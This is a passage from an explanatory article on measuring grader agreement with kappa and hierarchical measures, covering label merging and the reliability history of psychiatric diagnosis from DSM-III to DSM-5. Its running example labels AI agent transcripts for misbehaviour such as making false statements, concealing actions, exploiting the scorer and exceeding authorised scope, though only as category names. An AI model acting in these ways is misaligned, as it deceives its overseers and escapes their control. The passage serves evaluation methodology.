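With equal importance, the 100 transcripts score 0.56. Leaving out the scaling factor would give 0.46, and making the two categories twice as important as the labels would give 0.65. Like weighted kappa, the 0.56 is an average of simpler kappas. About half of the weight falls on the choice of category (0.84), a quarter on the choice between deception labels (0.20) and a quarter on the choice between rule-breaking labels (0.35). The evaluator doesn't have to set the credit for a near miss, but the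 method still gives it a value. On this data, weighted kappa with a credit of about 0.36 would give the same score.

Moons and Vandervieren developed the method for marking mathematics exams, and their worked example of a tree uses one. Three teachers marked six students' answers by ticking feedback items, such as "point A is correct". They could tick the item for a line segment only if they had ticked both of its end points, and the item for extending it to a full line only if they had ticked the segment. Each of the three main items was available 18 times, the segment 10 times and the full line 9 times. Each item's importance weight came from its marks, with a minimum of 0.5 so that items carrying no marks still counted.

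Kappa for the exam question was 0.69, compared with 0.60 for proportional overlap, but six students are too few to establish much. No formula for the standard error exists yet, so Moons and Vandervieren resampled the students 10,000 times and recalculated kappa each time. About 11% of the results fell below the "substantial" band on Landis and Koch's scale, and the highest band the researchers could support with 95% confidence was "fair".

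### Separate tests for category and label

Donner and Eliasziw (1997) use a series of nested tests for two graders instead of combining the levels. Each test is on a yes/no outcome that the researcher forms by merging some of the original labels. The researcher chooses these outcomes in advance because they matter to the study. Each test counts the cases where both graders said yes, both said no, or the two disagreed, and compares these counts with those that a given degree of agreement would produce.

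For the 100 transcripts, a natural first question is whether the misbehaviour was deception or rule-breaking. Kappa across all 100 is 0.84. The second question is whether the agent made a false statement or concealed an action. It applies only to the 46 transcripts that both graders called deception, and kappa is 0.19. (The table above has 0.20 because that method estimates how common each label is from every Deception choice, including those the other grader disputed.) The third question is which kind of rule-breaking occurred. It applies only to the 46 transcripts that both graders called rule-breaking, and kappa is 0.35.

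The standard-error formula from the University of York notes gives a 95% confidence interval of about −0.10 to 0.48 for the deception labels and 0.08 to 0.62 for the rule-breaking labels. So there is some evidence that graders A and B can tell exploiting the scorer from exceeding authorised scope, but no good evidence that they can tell a false statement from a concealed action better than chance. The combined value of 0.56 does not show this difference.

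Donner and Eliasziw designed the tests to be statistically independent. The category test determines which transcripts enter the label test, but it doesn't use how the graders divide those transcripts between labels. If the sample happens to have an unrepresentative rate of category disagreement, that therefore doesn't distort the label result.

The number of transcripts available to test each distinction shrinks quickly as levels are added. If the evaluator split "concealed action" into "concealed an error" and "concealed a forbidden step", only the 10 transcripts on which both graders chose "concealed action" could be used to test the new distinction. A three-level tree needs far more than 100 transcripts, or a sample that deliberately includes many cases of the rarer labels.

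Separate results are also useful when the steps require different skills. AgreeStat's *Analysis of Nominal-Scale Inter-Rater Reliability Data*, another chapter from Gwet's handbook, describes annotators who read clinical notes, mark the relevant words, name the medical finding and then say whether it was present or absent. There are 79 possible findings, each present or absent, so the last two steps together give 158 possible labels. An annotator who marks fever as present when the note says "without fever" has made a different kind of mistake from one who names the wrong condition, but a single kappa over 158 labels counts both simply as disagreement.

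### Scoring against a reference label

These methods all compare graders with each other. If the evaluator has reference labels, the usual tools are hierarchical precision and recall, which Svetlana Kiritchenko and colleagues proposed in the mid-2000s for programs that sort documents into a tree of topics. As in Artstein and Poesio's overlap method, the evaluator first replaces each label with the set of nodes on its path through the tree, so "concealed action" becomes {Deception, concealed action}. The set excludes the top of the tree because every label shares it, and including it would give partial credit even when two labels have nothing else in common.

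Hierarchical precision is the proportion of the grader's nodes that are also in the reference set. Hierarchical recall is the proportion of the reference nodes that the grader found. On the database transcript, with "concealed action" as the reference label, grader A chose "false statement". Each label has two nodes and they share one, so precision and recall are both 0.5.

To score a whole evaluation, the evaluator adds up the nodes across transcripts before dividing. Suppose grader B's labels are the reference for all 100 transcripts. Grader A matches both nodes on 59 transcripts and one node on 33, for a total of 151 out of 200 nodes, or 0.755. This equals weighted observed agreement with half credit for matching one node. Precision and recall are always equal when every label is at the same depth and each grader gives one label per transcript.

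Precision and recall differ when a grader stops at a higher level of the taxonomy or adds extra labels. If grader A had recorded only the category each time, precision would be 0.92, because 92 of the 100 categories match, but recall would be 0.46, because only 92 of the 200 reference nodes are matched. In the rewritten test example, if the reference is {L1, L3}, it expands to four nodes. Grader B's {L1} expands to two of those four, so its precision is 1 and its recall is 0.5. For a safety evaluator, low recall would often be the bigger worry, because it means graders are missing misbehaviour or describing it too vaguely.

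Neither figure corrects for chance, so a guesser would still score about 0.38 on the 100 transcripts. Bulla, Mongiovì and Gangemi (2025), in *Underperformance or Pluralism*, describe how this can confuse comparisons between AI and human graders. On a set of texts labelled for moral values, GPT-4 had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.55, while the human annotators had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.36. The two figures are on different scales, so the higher number doesn't show that GPT-4 did better.

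Bulla and colleagues score each annotator against the others. If one of two other annotators chose a label, a person who also chose it gets half credit. They then correct the resulting F1 score for chance, much as kappa does. To score a model, they put it in a person's place, still leaving out one person at a time so that the comparison is fair. On the moral values data, they found that recent models matched human performance. The method allows several labels per case and missing annotations, but it doesn't use a tree. An evaluator could add one by first replacing each label with its path in the tree.

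### What is a step in the tree worth?

Tree-based credit has been used outside medicine for some time. Geertzen and Bunt (2006), in *Measuring annotator agreement in a complex hierarchical dialogue act annotation scheme*, studied labels for dialogue acts, which describe what a speaker is doing with an utterance, such as asking, answering or promising. Their scheme, DIT++, has 86 labels, many of them in small trees. Standard kappa gives no credit for near misses, as Bunt (2005) had already pointed out in *A kappa statistic for muldimensional dialogue act annotation*. Geertzen and Bunt therefore used a weighted kappa whose credit depends on where the two labels sit in the taxonomy.

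According to *DIT++ Taxonomy of Dialogue Acts, Annotation Scheme, and DiAML*, each step down the DIT++ tree leads to a more specific act with stronger preconditions. For example, a check question ("You're coming, right?") is a yes/no question whose speaker already expects a particular answer. An annotator who labels it as an ordinary yes/no question has missed one condition but said nothing false. Steps down a taxonomy of misbehaviour rarely have such a clear meaning, so the measures' assumptions about them matter more.

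| Measure | Question it answers | What it assumes about steps |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional overlap | How much of their combined list of labels do the graders share? | Nothing, since it ignores the tree |
| Kraemer's ranked version | Do the graders put the same labels first? | Nothing, since it ignores the tree |
| Moons and Vandervieren's kappa | How well do the graders agree across all the choices open to them? | A choice counts for more if it comes up often and is hard to guess |
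| Donner and Eliasziw's tests | At which level do the graders stop agreeing? | Nothing, since it keeps the levels apart |
| Geertzen and Bunt's weighted kappa | How close in the tree are the graders' labels? | The weights set the value of each step |
| Hierarchical precision and recall | How much of the reference path did the grader find? | Every level is worth the same |

The last assumption is easy to exploit, even by accident. Suppose the evaluator adds a pointless level to the taxonomy by putting every deception label under "deceiving a person", which sits under Deception, and does the same for rule-breaking. The graders behave exactly as before, but a near miss now shares two nodes out of three instead of one out of two, so the score on the 100 transcripts rises from 0.755 to 0.81. Adding a level at the bottom instead would lower the score to 0.70, even if the graders agreed on the new,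 finer label every time they had agreed on the old one, because a near miss would share only one node out of three.

Aris Kosmopoulos and colleagues, who later compared measures of this kind, objected that adding every ancestor distorts the penalty for labels with many ancestors. They preferred to count nodes only up to the nearest ancestor the two labels share. Two labels with the same parent then score 0.5, however many levels lie above them.

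Adding the pointless level would leave Moons and Vandervieren's kappa at 0.56, because a grader who chooses Deception always chooses its only child too, so the second choice adds nothing. But the kappa does depend on how finely the evaluator divides each category. Suppose two categories are equally common, and one is divided into ten equally common labels and the other into two. Below the top level, the first category counts 1.8 times as much as the second. An evaluator with a detailed list of deceptions and only a rough list of rule-breaking would therefore get a score that mostly reflects deception, unless the importance weights correct for it.

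## When does merging labels make agreement look better than it is?

If graders often disagree about which of two deception labels applies, an evaluator can count both as "deception". Merging labels never lowers raw agreement, the percentage of transcripts on which the graders agree, even when the merger makes no sense. For example, merging "false statement" with "exploiting the scorer" would raise agreement between graders A and B from 59 to 61 of the 100 transcripts.

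Chance agreement rises too, from 7% with 14 equally common labels to 33% with three equally common categories. If graders agree on 60% of transcripts using the 14 labels, kappa is 0.57. Once the labels are merged into three categories, the graders would have to agree on 71% to keep kappa at 0.57. If they agreed on 68%, kappa would fall even though raw agreement had risen.

*Cohen's kappa can always be increased and decreased by combining categories* (Warrens, 2010) shows this in an example from Cohen's 1960 paper. (The "categories" in the title are the labels in a taxonomy.) For each of 200 children, the mother and father each chose which of three personality types best described the child. They agreed on 70% of the children, and kappa was 0.49. Merging the first two types raises agreement to 82%, but it also raises chance agreement from 41% to 74%, so kappa falls to 0.31. Merging the last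 two types instead raises kappa to 0.56.

### Which mergers raise kappa?

Kappa is 1 minus the ratio of observed to chance disagreement. On the 100 transcripts, that ratio is 0.41/0.747, or 0.55. Merging labels reduces both observed and chance disagreement, and kappa rises if observed disagreement shrinks by a larger proportion. The statistician H. J. A. Schouten published a test for this in 1986. For any two labels, divide the observed disagreement between them by the disagreement expected by chance. Merging the two labels raises kappa if the result is above the overall ratio, here 0.55, and lowers kappa if it is below.

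| Labels merged | Observed disagreement removed | Chance disagreement removed | Ratio | Kappa after merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 and L2 | 0.18 | 0.122 | 1.48 | 0.63 |
| L3 and L4 | 0.15 | 0.125 | 1.20 | 0.58 |
| L2 and L4 | 0.02 | 0.103 | 0.19 | 0.39 |
| L2 and L3 | 0.02 | 0.107 | 0.19 | 0.39 |
| L1 and L4 | 0.02 | 0.142 | 0.14 | 0.36 |
| L1 and L3 | 0.02 | 0.148 | 0.14 | 0.35 |

Merging L1 with L2 removes 44% of the observed disagreement but only 16% of the chance disagreement. Merging L1 with L3 removes 5% of the observed disagreement and 20% of the chance disagreement.

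The difference is larger when the evaluator merges all four labels into two groups. Merging L1 with L2 and L3 with L4 restores the original categories and gives a kappa of 0.84. Merging L1 with L3 and L2 with L4 gives 0.25, below the unmerged 0.45. With this second grouping, raw agreement still rises from 59% to 63%, but chance agreement doubles to 50%. The 33 transcripts on which the graders chose different labels from the same original category still count as disagreements.

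Schouten's test also works for partial credit, since merging two labels has the same effect as giving full credit for confusing them. According to *about the cluster kappa coefficient*, giving more credit for confusing a pair of labels raises kappa only if the pair's ratio is above 1 minus the current kappa.

### Warrens's theorem

Warrens's 2010 paper proves that almost any table with three or more labels has a pair that raises kappa when merged and another pair that lowers it. This is because the overall ratio is a weighted average of the ratios for the separate pairs. Unless all the pairs have the same ratio, at least one must be above the average and at least one below it. By Schouten's test, merging a pair above the average raises kappa, and merging a pair below it lowers kappa.

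The theorem requires at least two nonzero off-diagonal cells that differ from each other. This condition is slightly too weak, because the pairs can have equal ratios even when the cells differ. *On Agreement Tables with Constant Kappa Values* (Warrens, 2014) gives a table of 50 cases that meets the 2010 condition, yet all three pairs of labels have a ratio of 0.397. Kappa is 0.60 both before and after merging any two labels. Partial credit doesn't change kappa for such a table either, provided the credit doesn't depend on which grader chose which label. Perfect agreement is a more obvious exception, since kappa stays at 1. Real data will rarely produce exactly equal ratios, but the ratios may be close enough that no merger changes kappa much.

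The theorem doesn't identify the pairs or give the size of the change in kappa. Repeated mergers can change kappa a great deal. One of Warrens's examples compares the occupational status of 3,500 British fathers and sons, using five levels. Kappa is 0.18 for the full table. Merging levels until two remain can raise it to 0.41 or lower it to −0.28, depending on which levels are merged.

A later paper, *Cohen's kappa is a weighted average* (Warrens, 2011), explains why merging labels doesn't always raise kappa. It takes every grouping of the same shape, such as all the ways of sorting four labels into two pairs, and weights each grouping's kappa by 1 minus its chance agreement. The weighted average is exactly the unmerged kappa. Four labels form two pairs in only three ways, and on the 100 transcripts their kappas are 0.84, 0.25 and 0.26. The weights are nearly equal, and the average is 0.45.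 Only the first grouping raises kappa, and an evaluator who picked one of the three at random would gain roughly nothing on average.

A sensible grouping can still lower kappa. Warrens illustrates this with a survey of 2,574 people that compared their religion at age 16 with their religion in 2004. Kappa is 0.67 with four labels (Protestant, Catholic, Jewish, and "none or other"). Merging Protestant with Catholic, and Jewish with "none or other", lowers it to 0.46. Few people had moved between Protestant and Catholic, so merging those labels removed little disagreement. More had moved between Protestant and "none or other", and those moves still count as disagreement after the merger.

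The theorem extends to more than two graders, but then the effect of a merger can depend on what counts as agreement. *A family of multi-rater kappas that can always be increased and decreased* (Warrens, 2012) uses three pathologists' diagnoses of 118 slides of cervical tissue, with five labels from "negative" to "invasive carcinoma". After the two mildest labels are merged, adding the third mildest lowers the kappa based on pairs of pathologists from 0.47 to 0.44, but raises the kappa that requires all three to agree from 0.43 to 0.44.

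Gains and losses from merging labels balance out for kappa, but not for the older coefficient S. *The effect of combining categories on Bennett, Alpert and Goldstein's S* (2012) reports that for most types of grouping, the average S after merging is higher than the original S. On the 100 transcripts, S is 0.45 for the four labels. If the evaluator compares each label in turn with the other three combined, the four values of S average 0.59. S is therefore a poor choice for comparing agreement on labels with agreement on categories.

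### What the 0.84 hides

The category kappa of 0.84 ignores which label each grader chose within a category, so agreement on the exact labels could vary widely without changing it.

Suppose the graders had agreed on categories exactly as before but had picked labels within each category at random, at their usual rates. They would have chosen the same label on about 47 transcripts, and the exact kappa would be 0.29. If they had chosen the same label every time they agreed on the category, the exact kappa would be about 0.89. The category kappa is 0.84 in both cases. Psychiatrists had a long dispute over such class-level figures after DSM-III, the American diagnostic manual, was published in 1980.

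In Donner and Eliasziw's nested tests, the real graders had a kappa of only 0.19 for the deception labels and 0.35 for the rule-breaking labels. The data therefore support the two categories far better than the four labels.

A kappa of 0.19 means that knowing one grader's label is little help in predicting the other's. When both graders chose Deception, grader B chose "false statement" 64% of the time when grader A did, and 44% of the time when A chose "concealed action". A reported 30 false statements and 20 concealed actions, while B reported 28 and 22. An evaluator who compared only these totals would think that the graders nearly agreed, although they agreed on just 18 of the false statements.

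Warrens recommends publishing a separate kappa for each label, which compares that label with all the others combined. He repeats the advice in *New Interpretations of Cohen's Kappa* (2014), because a single overall figure can't show that graders agree well on one label and badly on another. Separate kappas are better than the overall kappa alone, but they can also make agreement on a label look better than it is. "False statement" gets 0.47 on this measure, much more than 0.19, because most of the transcripts without that label are cases of rule-breaking, which graders easily tell apart from deception. Testing whether graders can distinguish two similar labels requires looking at the transcripts where those labels were the real alternatives.

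### Choosing a grouping after seeing the results

Schouten's test is a good way to find labels that graders confuse, and merging the labels it finds raises kappa. If an evaluator uses the test to choose a grouping and then reports kappa for the same transcripts, the result will usually be too high, because some of the confusion that guided the choice was due to chance.

If two graders use four labels equally often, agree on 59% of transcripts in the long run and confuse every pair of labels equally often, then all three ways of sorting the labels into two pairs have the same true kappa, 0.45. In any batch of 100 transcripts, though, the graders will confuse some pairs of labels more than others by chance, and one grouping will have a higher kappa than the rest. An evaluator who always reports the highest of the three will overstate kappa by about 0.06 on average. When the same graders label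 another 100 transcripts, the kappa for that grouping will average 0.45.

With only three possible groupings, there is little room for luck, but the number of groupings grows very quickly as labels are added. There are nearly 789,000 ways to divide 14 labels into three categories. An evaluator can introduce bias without trying them all, because looking at a table of disagreements and merging the labels most often confused with each other has much the same effect.

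Choosing a grouping after seeing the results creates more bias when several groupings have similar scores, or when a few transcripts decide which one scores highest. Graders A and B disagreed on 41 transcripts. Grouping the labels into Deception and Rule-breaking turns 33 of those disagreements into agreements, while each of the other two groupings does so for only 4. The best grouping would score highest in practically any batch from these graders, so choosing it afterwards would add almost nothing to the 0.84.

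Fixing the grouping before anyone sees the grades removes the bias, since the choice can't depend on chance patterns in the data. Donner and Eliasziw require this for their tests. In *Beyond kappa*, a review of agreement measures, Banerjee, Capozzoli and colleagues (1999) describe the same rule for weighted kappa, where researchers set the weights before collecting the data. A grouping is a set of weights that are all 0 or 1, so the same rule should apply to it.

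Evaluators often can't know in advance which labels graders will confuse. They can use one batch of transcripts to choose the grouping and a new batch to measure agreement. The luck that favoured a grouping in the first batch doesn't carry over to the second, so the second kappa is a fair estimate. Splitting the existing transcripts also works, but the estimate is less precise. With 50 transcripts instead of 100, the margin of error around a kappa of 0.84 grows from about 0.11 to 0.15. The new batch should resemble the transcripts that the evaluator cares about, because kappa depends on the mix of cases. If other people will do the grading later, the second batch also needs new graders, because A and B may share a confusion that nobody else has.

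Merging labels can raise agreement even on new transcripts without producing a meaningful category. Suppose a badly written guide leads graders to confuse "false statement" with "exceeding authorised scope". Merging the two would raise kappa on the first batch and every later one, but the new category would combine lying with using forbidden permissions. Rewriting the guide would be better than merging the labels. Warrens warns that a merged scale can be more reliable but lose face validity, meaning that it no longer looks like a sensible measure of what it is supposed to measure.

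### The case for merging

Merging two labels is still reasonable when graders can barely tell them apart, because keeping both gives the results a precision they don't have. An engineer who sees 30 false statements and 20 concealed actions in grader A's report might decide to work on false statements first, but many of those 30 labels would change if grader B did the grading. Reporting 50 cases of deception instead loses very little information and is less likely to lead the engineer to prioritize the wrong problem.

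Kappa is unstable for rare labels because one more agreement can change it a lot. Suppose two graders each use a label on 3 transcripts out of 100. Kappa for that label against all the others is 0.31 if they share one of those transcripts and 0.66 if they share two. Kappa is much steadier for a pooled label that each grader uses 15 times, rising only from 0.53 to 0.61 when the number of shared transcripts goes from nine to ten.

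*Measuring Diagnostic Agreement* (Langenbucher, Labouvie and Morgenstern, 1996) cites a 1981 recommendation not to use kappa for a diagnosis that applies to 5% of cases or fewer. But its data show that rarity doesn't always lower kappa. The study compared diagnoses of drug dependence under two editions of the American diagnostic manual in 370 people who used various substances. For opiate dependence, kappa was 0.90 in the whole sample, where about one person in six had the diagnosis, but 0.73 among people with at least one symptom, most of whom had it. The whole sample included many people who clearly had no opiate problem, and the two editions easily agreed about them. The study compared sets of criteria rather than graders, and about one in six isn't very rare. Still, it suggests that the better argument for pooling rare labels is that their kappas are unstable, not that they are bound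 to be low.

Measuring agreement reliably also takes fewer transcripts when there are fewer labels. Banerjee and colleagues report that, in simulations, a reliable confidence interval for a weighted kappa required at least 16k² transcripts, where k is the number of labels. That comes to 256 transcripts for four labels and 64 for two categories, so the 100 transcripts are enough for the categories but not for the labels. A taxonomy with 14 labels would need 3,136 transcripts, while three categories would need 144. These are rough guides, but few evaluators can pay people to grade 3,000 transcripts twice.

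Pooling rare labels is also less open to bias than pooling labels that graders confuse with each other, if the evaluator sets the rule beforehand. For example, any label used on fewer than 5% of transcripts might count only towards its category. Such a rule depends on how often graders use a label, not on whether they agree about it, so it is much less likely to select mergers that happen to raise kappa.

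Graders should record the specific labels even when merging them is acceptable. An evaluator can merge labels after grading, but if the form asked only for a category, nobody can later work out how well the graders would have agreed on the specific labels within it.

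## How did psychiatry measure agreement on classes of diagnosis?

Psychiatric diagnoses are grouped into classes, much like the labels for the 100 transcripts. Paranoid personality disorder, for example, belongs to the class of personality disorders. In the trials for DSM-III, the 1980 edition of the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, the developers counted two clinicians as fully agreeing when they chose different diagnoses from the same class. Many readers concluded that psychiatrists could now agree on specific diagnoses, which the trials hadn't tested.

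### Partial credit for similar diagnoses

Before kappa, researchers usually reported agreement as a plain percentage. In *Reliability of Psychiatric Diagnoses*, a 1962 study by Aaron Beck and colleagues, pairs of psychiatrists independently examined 153 patients and agreed on the specific diagnosis for 54% of them. When both psychiatrists were certain, they agreed 81% of the time, so much of the disagreement was over patients whose diagnosis at least one of them doubted.

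The 54% agreement was better than chance, but the percentage alone doesn't show by how much. If each psychiatrist had used the same diagnosis for half of the patients, chance would have produced at least 25% agreement, and kappa would have been at most 0.39.

In 1967, Robert Spitzer, Jacob Cohen, Joseph Fleiss and Jean Endicott proposed a chance-corrected measure for psychiatric diagnosis that gave partial credit when two diagnoses were similar. Cohen published the general method, weighted kappa, a year later. The credit for each pair of diagnoses had to come from a clinical judgement about how serious it would be to confuse them, because it couldn't be derived statistically.

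An invented 200-case example from Fleiss and colleagues shows how much that judgement affects kappa. Two raters give each case one of three numbered labels, and they disagree on 60 cases. Partial credit for those disagreements adds the equivalent of about 17 agreements and raises kappa from 0.43 to 0.51. Nearly 15 of the 17 come from the 22 cases where one rater chose label 2 and the other chose label 3, because each earns two-thirds of an agreement. If labels 2 and 3 had been a single class, those 22 cases would have counted as full agreements and kappa would have been 0.60.

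Spitzer and his colleagues therefore had a method for scoring near misses more than ten years before DSM-III, but the DSM-III trials reported agreement on classes.

### The 1974 reanalysis

Spitzer and Fleiss (1974), in *A Re-analysis of the Reliability of Psychiatric Diagnosis*, used kappa to recalculate the results of six earlier studies. They argued that a reliable diagnostic system might still be invalid, but "assuredly an unreliable system must be invalid". Across 18 diagnostic categories, some much broader than others, kappa ranged from 0.10 to 0.90 and averaged 0.52.

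They considered reliability satisfactory for only three categories: mental deficiency (then the term for intellectual disability), alcoholism and organic brain syndrome. They called it "no better than fair" for psychosis and schizophrenia, and poor for everything else.

Organic brain syndrome covers mental disturbances with a physical cause in the brain. Spitzer and Fleiss found reliability satisfactory for the syndrome as a whole but not for its subtypes. Psychiatrists were more consistent in recognising that a problem was organic than in identifying which organic problem it was, just as graders A and B agree about deception but not about which kind.

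The adjectives Spitzer and Fleiss used to describe agreement became almost as influential as the kappas. In *The Myth of the Reliability of DSM*, Kirk and Kutchins (1994) worked out the range of kappas each adjective covered. "Poor" covered about 0.1 to 0.6, "no better than fair" about 0.3 to 0.7, and "only satisfactory" about 0.6 to 0.9, so a kappa of 0.60 could fall under any of the three. Kirk and Kutchins also note that psychiatrists had agreed more often than expected by chance on every category in every study, which a more sympathetic writer could have presented as an achievement. They think Spitzer and Fleiss had a reason to be negative, because they were developing new diagnostic methods and Spitzer was about to lead the work on DSM-III.

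That motive doesn't make the verdict wrong. An average kappa of 0.52 is low, and the values for some categories were much lower.

### What the DSM-III trials counted as agreement

In a paper written before DSM-III, Spitzer and colleagues wrote that the largest source of unreliability was differences in the criteria psychiatrists used to include or exclude a diagnosis. They proposed that the new manual specify criteria for each disorder. *The Selling of DSM* (Kirk and Kutchins, 1992) calls this source criterion variance. It also discusses information variance, which arises when clinicians ask different questions or get different answers to the same ones. Listing criteria can reduce criterion variance but does much less to reduce information variance.

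To test the draft manual, the developers invited clinicians across the United States to pair up with a colleague, diagnose several patients independently and send in the results. Some pairs attended the same interview, while others interviewed the patient separately. *DSM-III field trials* (1979), by Spitzer, Forman and Nee, gives the overall kappas for 281 adults in the first phase. Axis I of the manual contained clinical syndromes such as schizophrenia, and Axis II contained personality disorders and specific developmental disorders.

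| | Joint interview | Separate interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Axis I | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| Axis II | 0.61 | 0.54 |

Agreement was higher in joint interviews, as one would expect when both clinicians hear the same answers. But the difference isn't a clean measure of information variance, because the two columns come from different patients. The separate interviews are closer to ordinary practice, where a patient who sees a second psychiatrist has to tell their story again.

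Each kappa measured agreement about a class of disorders. Kirk and Kutchins give the example of a patient whom one clinician diagnoses with paranoid personality disorder and the other with narcissistic personality disorder. The trial counted this as perfect agreement because both clinicians had found a personality disorder. In their own description of the trial, the developers likewise treated a kappa above 0.7 as good agreement about whether the patient had any disorder within the class.

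Using classes was practical because the 281 adults were spread across the whole manual, which left many diagnoses with fewer than six patients. A separate kappa for each of those diagnoses would have been nearly meaningless. But the pooled result can't show whether clinicians could tell paranoid from narcissistic personality disorder.

Kappa for Axis II was only 0.54 in separate interviews, even though clinicians didn't have to name the same personality disorder. The widest classes also didn't always have the highest kappas. Kappa was 0.59 for all affective disorders (disorders of mood) and 0.65 for the narrower group of major affective disorders. Warrens's examples show how this can happen: widening a class can raise chance agreement enough to lower kappa.

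### The case against the class-level figures

In the manual, the developers called reliability "quite good" for most classes and generally higher than under earlier editions. Outside readers made stronger claims. Gerald Klerman, a prominent psychiatrist, wrote in 1984 that "in principle, the reliability problem has been solved". In the 1983 review *The reliability of psychiatric and psychological diagnosis*, Matarazzo argued that recent research had dramatically changed what could be concluded about diagnostic judgements, and described DSM-III as remarkably reliable.

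Kirk and Kutchins thought the evidence supported none of this. They objected to the class-level scoring and to how much the kappas varied. For some major classes, the values ranged from 0 to 1. Among the children in the first phase, six of the 13 Axis I kappas were 1.0, but three of these were based on a single patient, one on two patients and two on four. Average reliability was lower in the second phase of the trials in three of the four comparisons they could make. It was also lower in a separate study where clinicians diagnosed written case summaries, although they all had the same information.

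Their third complaint was that the developers had changed the meaning of the adjectives they used for kappa values. In 1974, a kappa of 0.66 would have been "only satisfactory" at best, and might have been "no better than fair". In 1980, the developers claimed high reliability on the basis of similar values. This criticism holds up well. The 0.66 from separate interviews is below even the developers' own threshold of 0.7 for good agreement on a class. Only the joint interviews on Axis I exceeded that threshold.

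The developers have a better defence against the first complaint. They usually wrote that reliability was good for "classes" or "major diagnostic classes", which was accurate. Many people who praised the manual dropped that qualification and wrote about diagnosis in general. Kirk and Kutchins note that the developers did nothing to discourage this, and the detailed results were in a six-page appendix that few clinicians would have studied. Still, readers' use of the class-level scores to answer a different question was a bigger problem than any error in the scores.

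In 1987, Spitzer and Fleiss, with Patrick Shrout, also defended kappa against the objection that it falls when a diagnosis is rare. If that defence succeeds, it justifies using kappa, but it doesn't help decide whether two different personality disorders should count as a match.

Nobody knows how much of the apparent improvement over earlier editions came from the new manual. Spitzer, Forman and Nee suggested several causes, including the explicit criteria, the separation of Axis I from Axis II and changes to the classification. Kirk and Kutchins point out that no study had directly compared DSM-III with its predecessors. The scoring rule could also explain part of the improvement over the 0.52 from 1974, since some of the 18 earlier categories were narrower than the DSM-III classes.

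In 1992, researchers who had helped develop DSM-III and its 1987 revision published a test of the manual under more favourable conditions. It covered 592 people, each interviewed by two clinicians. The clinicians were experienced, had trained extensively for the study and followed a structured interview, which set out the questions to ask. Kappa averaged 0.61 among psychiatric patients and 0.37 among people who weren't patients. Kirk and Kutchins concluded that reliability had improved very little in three decades. The result for patients supports their conclusion better than the result for non-patients, because mental disorders are presumably much rarer among non-patients, and that alone would tend to lower kappa even if the clinicians were equally skilled.

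### The DSM-5 field trials

For DSM-5, published in 2013, the American Psychiatric Association ran a much more rigorous trial of specific diagnoses, described in *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part I* (Clarke et al., 2013). At 11 academic centres, 279 clinicians interviewed 2,246 patients. More than 86% of the patients returned between four hours and two weeks later for a second interview with a different clinician, who did not know what the first had concluded. The researchers chose an interval long enough for the two diagnoses to be independent but short enough that few patients would recover or develop a new disorder in between.

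The clinicians interviewed patients in their usual way and then completed a computer checklist of symptoms. Their training, mainly a one-hour online session and a three-hour meeting, was similar to what any clinician could get after publication. The trial therefore included information variance, which the joint interviews for DSM-III had mostly removed.

Rare diagnoses were the main statistical difficulty. Clarke and colleagues calculated that an adequately precise kappa for a disorder affecting 5% of a clinic's patients would need 28 patients with the disorder, or a simple random sample of 560. They instead sorted patients into groups by existing diagnosis or symptoms and selected extra patients from the rare groups. A patient who fitted several groups went into the rarest one. When calculating kappa, they weighted each group by its share of the clinic's patients. Without those weights,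 the extra cases would have tended to raise kappa, for the same reason that adding examples of rare misbehaviour to a test set does.

The trials used intraclass kappa, which is calculated separately for each diagnosis. It equals the chance that the second clinician makes the diagnosis when the first one did, minus the chance when the first did not. At the Houston site, kappa for major depressive disorder was 0.25 and clinicians diagnosed it in 36% of patients. It follows that the second clinician had about a 52% chance of diagnosing depression when the first had done so, and a 27% chance when the first had not. For post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) at the same site, where kappa was 0.69, the two chances were about 82% and 13%.

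Kappa is easy to get wrong, even for specialists. *The Initial Field Trials of DSM-5*, an editorial published with the results, explains the statistic to clinicians using the example of an illness that appears in 10% of patients and two colleagues who agree 85% of the time. It gives their kappa as 0.46. But if each colleague diagnoses the illness in 10% of patients, they would agree on 82% of patients by chance, and their kappa is 0.17. They would need to agree on about 90% of patients to reach 0.46.

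*DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* (Regier et al., 2013) reports precise enough results for 15 adult and eight child diagnoses. These are some of the highest and lowest results, combined across sites where more than one site tested the diagnosis.

| Diagnosis | Kappa | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Major neurocognitive disorder (including dementia) | 0.78 | 0.68 to 0.88 |
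| Autism spectrum disorder (children) | 0.69 | 0.58 to 0.79 |
| PTSD | 0.67 | 0.59 to 0.75 |
| Bipolar I disorder | 0.56 | 0.45 to 0.67 |
| Borderline personality disorder | 0.54 | 0.43 to 0.66 |
| Schizophrenia | 0.46 | 0.34 to 0.59 |
| Alcohol use disorder | 0.40 | 0.27 to 0.54 |
| Major depressive disorder (adults) | 0.28 | 0.20 to 0.35 |
| Generalized anxiety disorder | 0.20 | 0.02 to 0.36 |
| Mixed anxiety-depressive disorder (adults) | −0.004 | −0.10 to 0.09 |

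Some of the combined figures hide large differences between sites. Kappa for borderline personality disorder was 0.75 in Toronto and 0.34 in Houston, and kappa for bipolar I disorder was 0.73 at the Mayo Clinic and 0.27 in San Antonio. In both cases the confidence intervals don't overlap, so sampling error is unlikely to explain the difference.

The result for depression was the most embarrassing, because the diagnosis is so common and its criteria hadn't changed from the previous edition. Regier and colleagues attribute the result partly to many patients having several disorders. If one clinician diagnoses a patient with PTSD, depression, generalized anxiety and alcohol use disorder, while another thinks PTSD explains all of the symptoms, they agree about PTSD but disagree about the other three. The editorial adds that the criteria for depression cover everyone from severely disabled patients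 to people who never seek treatment. This makes it harder for two clinicians to agree on who has depression.

DSM-5 also merged some earlier diagnoses. Autism spectrum disorder replaced several, including autistic disorder and Asperger's disorder. Complex somatic symptom disorder, with a kappa of 0.61, combined diagnoses such as hypochondriasis and somatization disorder, and major neurocognitive disorder covered several kinds of dementia. These were three of the five diagnoses with kappas of 0.60 or more. Two clinicians who would once have disagreed over whether a patient had Asperger's disorder or autistic disorder now gave the same label, so their disagreement no longer appeared in the data.

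Regier and colleagues suggest these broader diagnoses as a model for future revisions. The trial doesn't show that merging made them reliable, because nobody scored the same interviews with the old labels. Alcohol use disorder, which merged abuse with dependence, had a kappa of only 0.40.

### Is a kappa between 0.2 and 0.4 acceptable?

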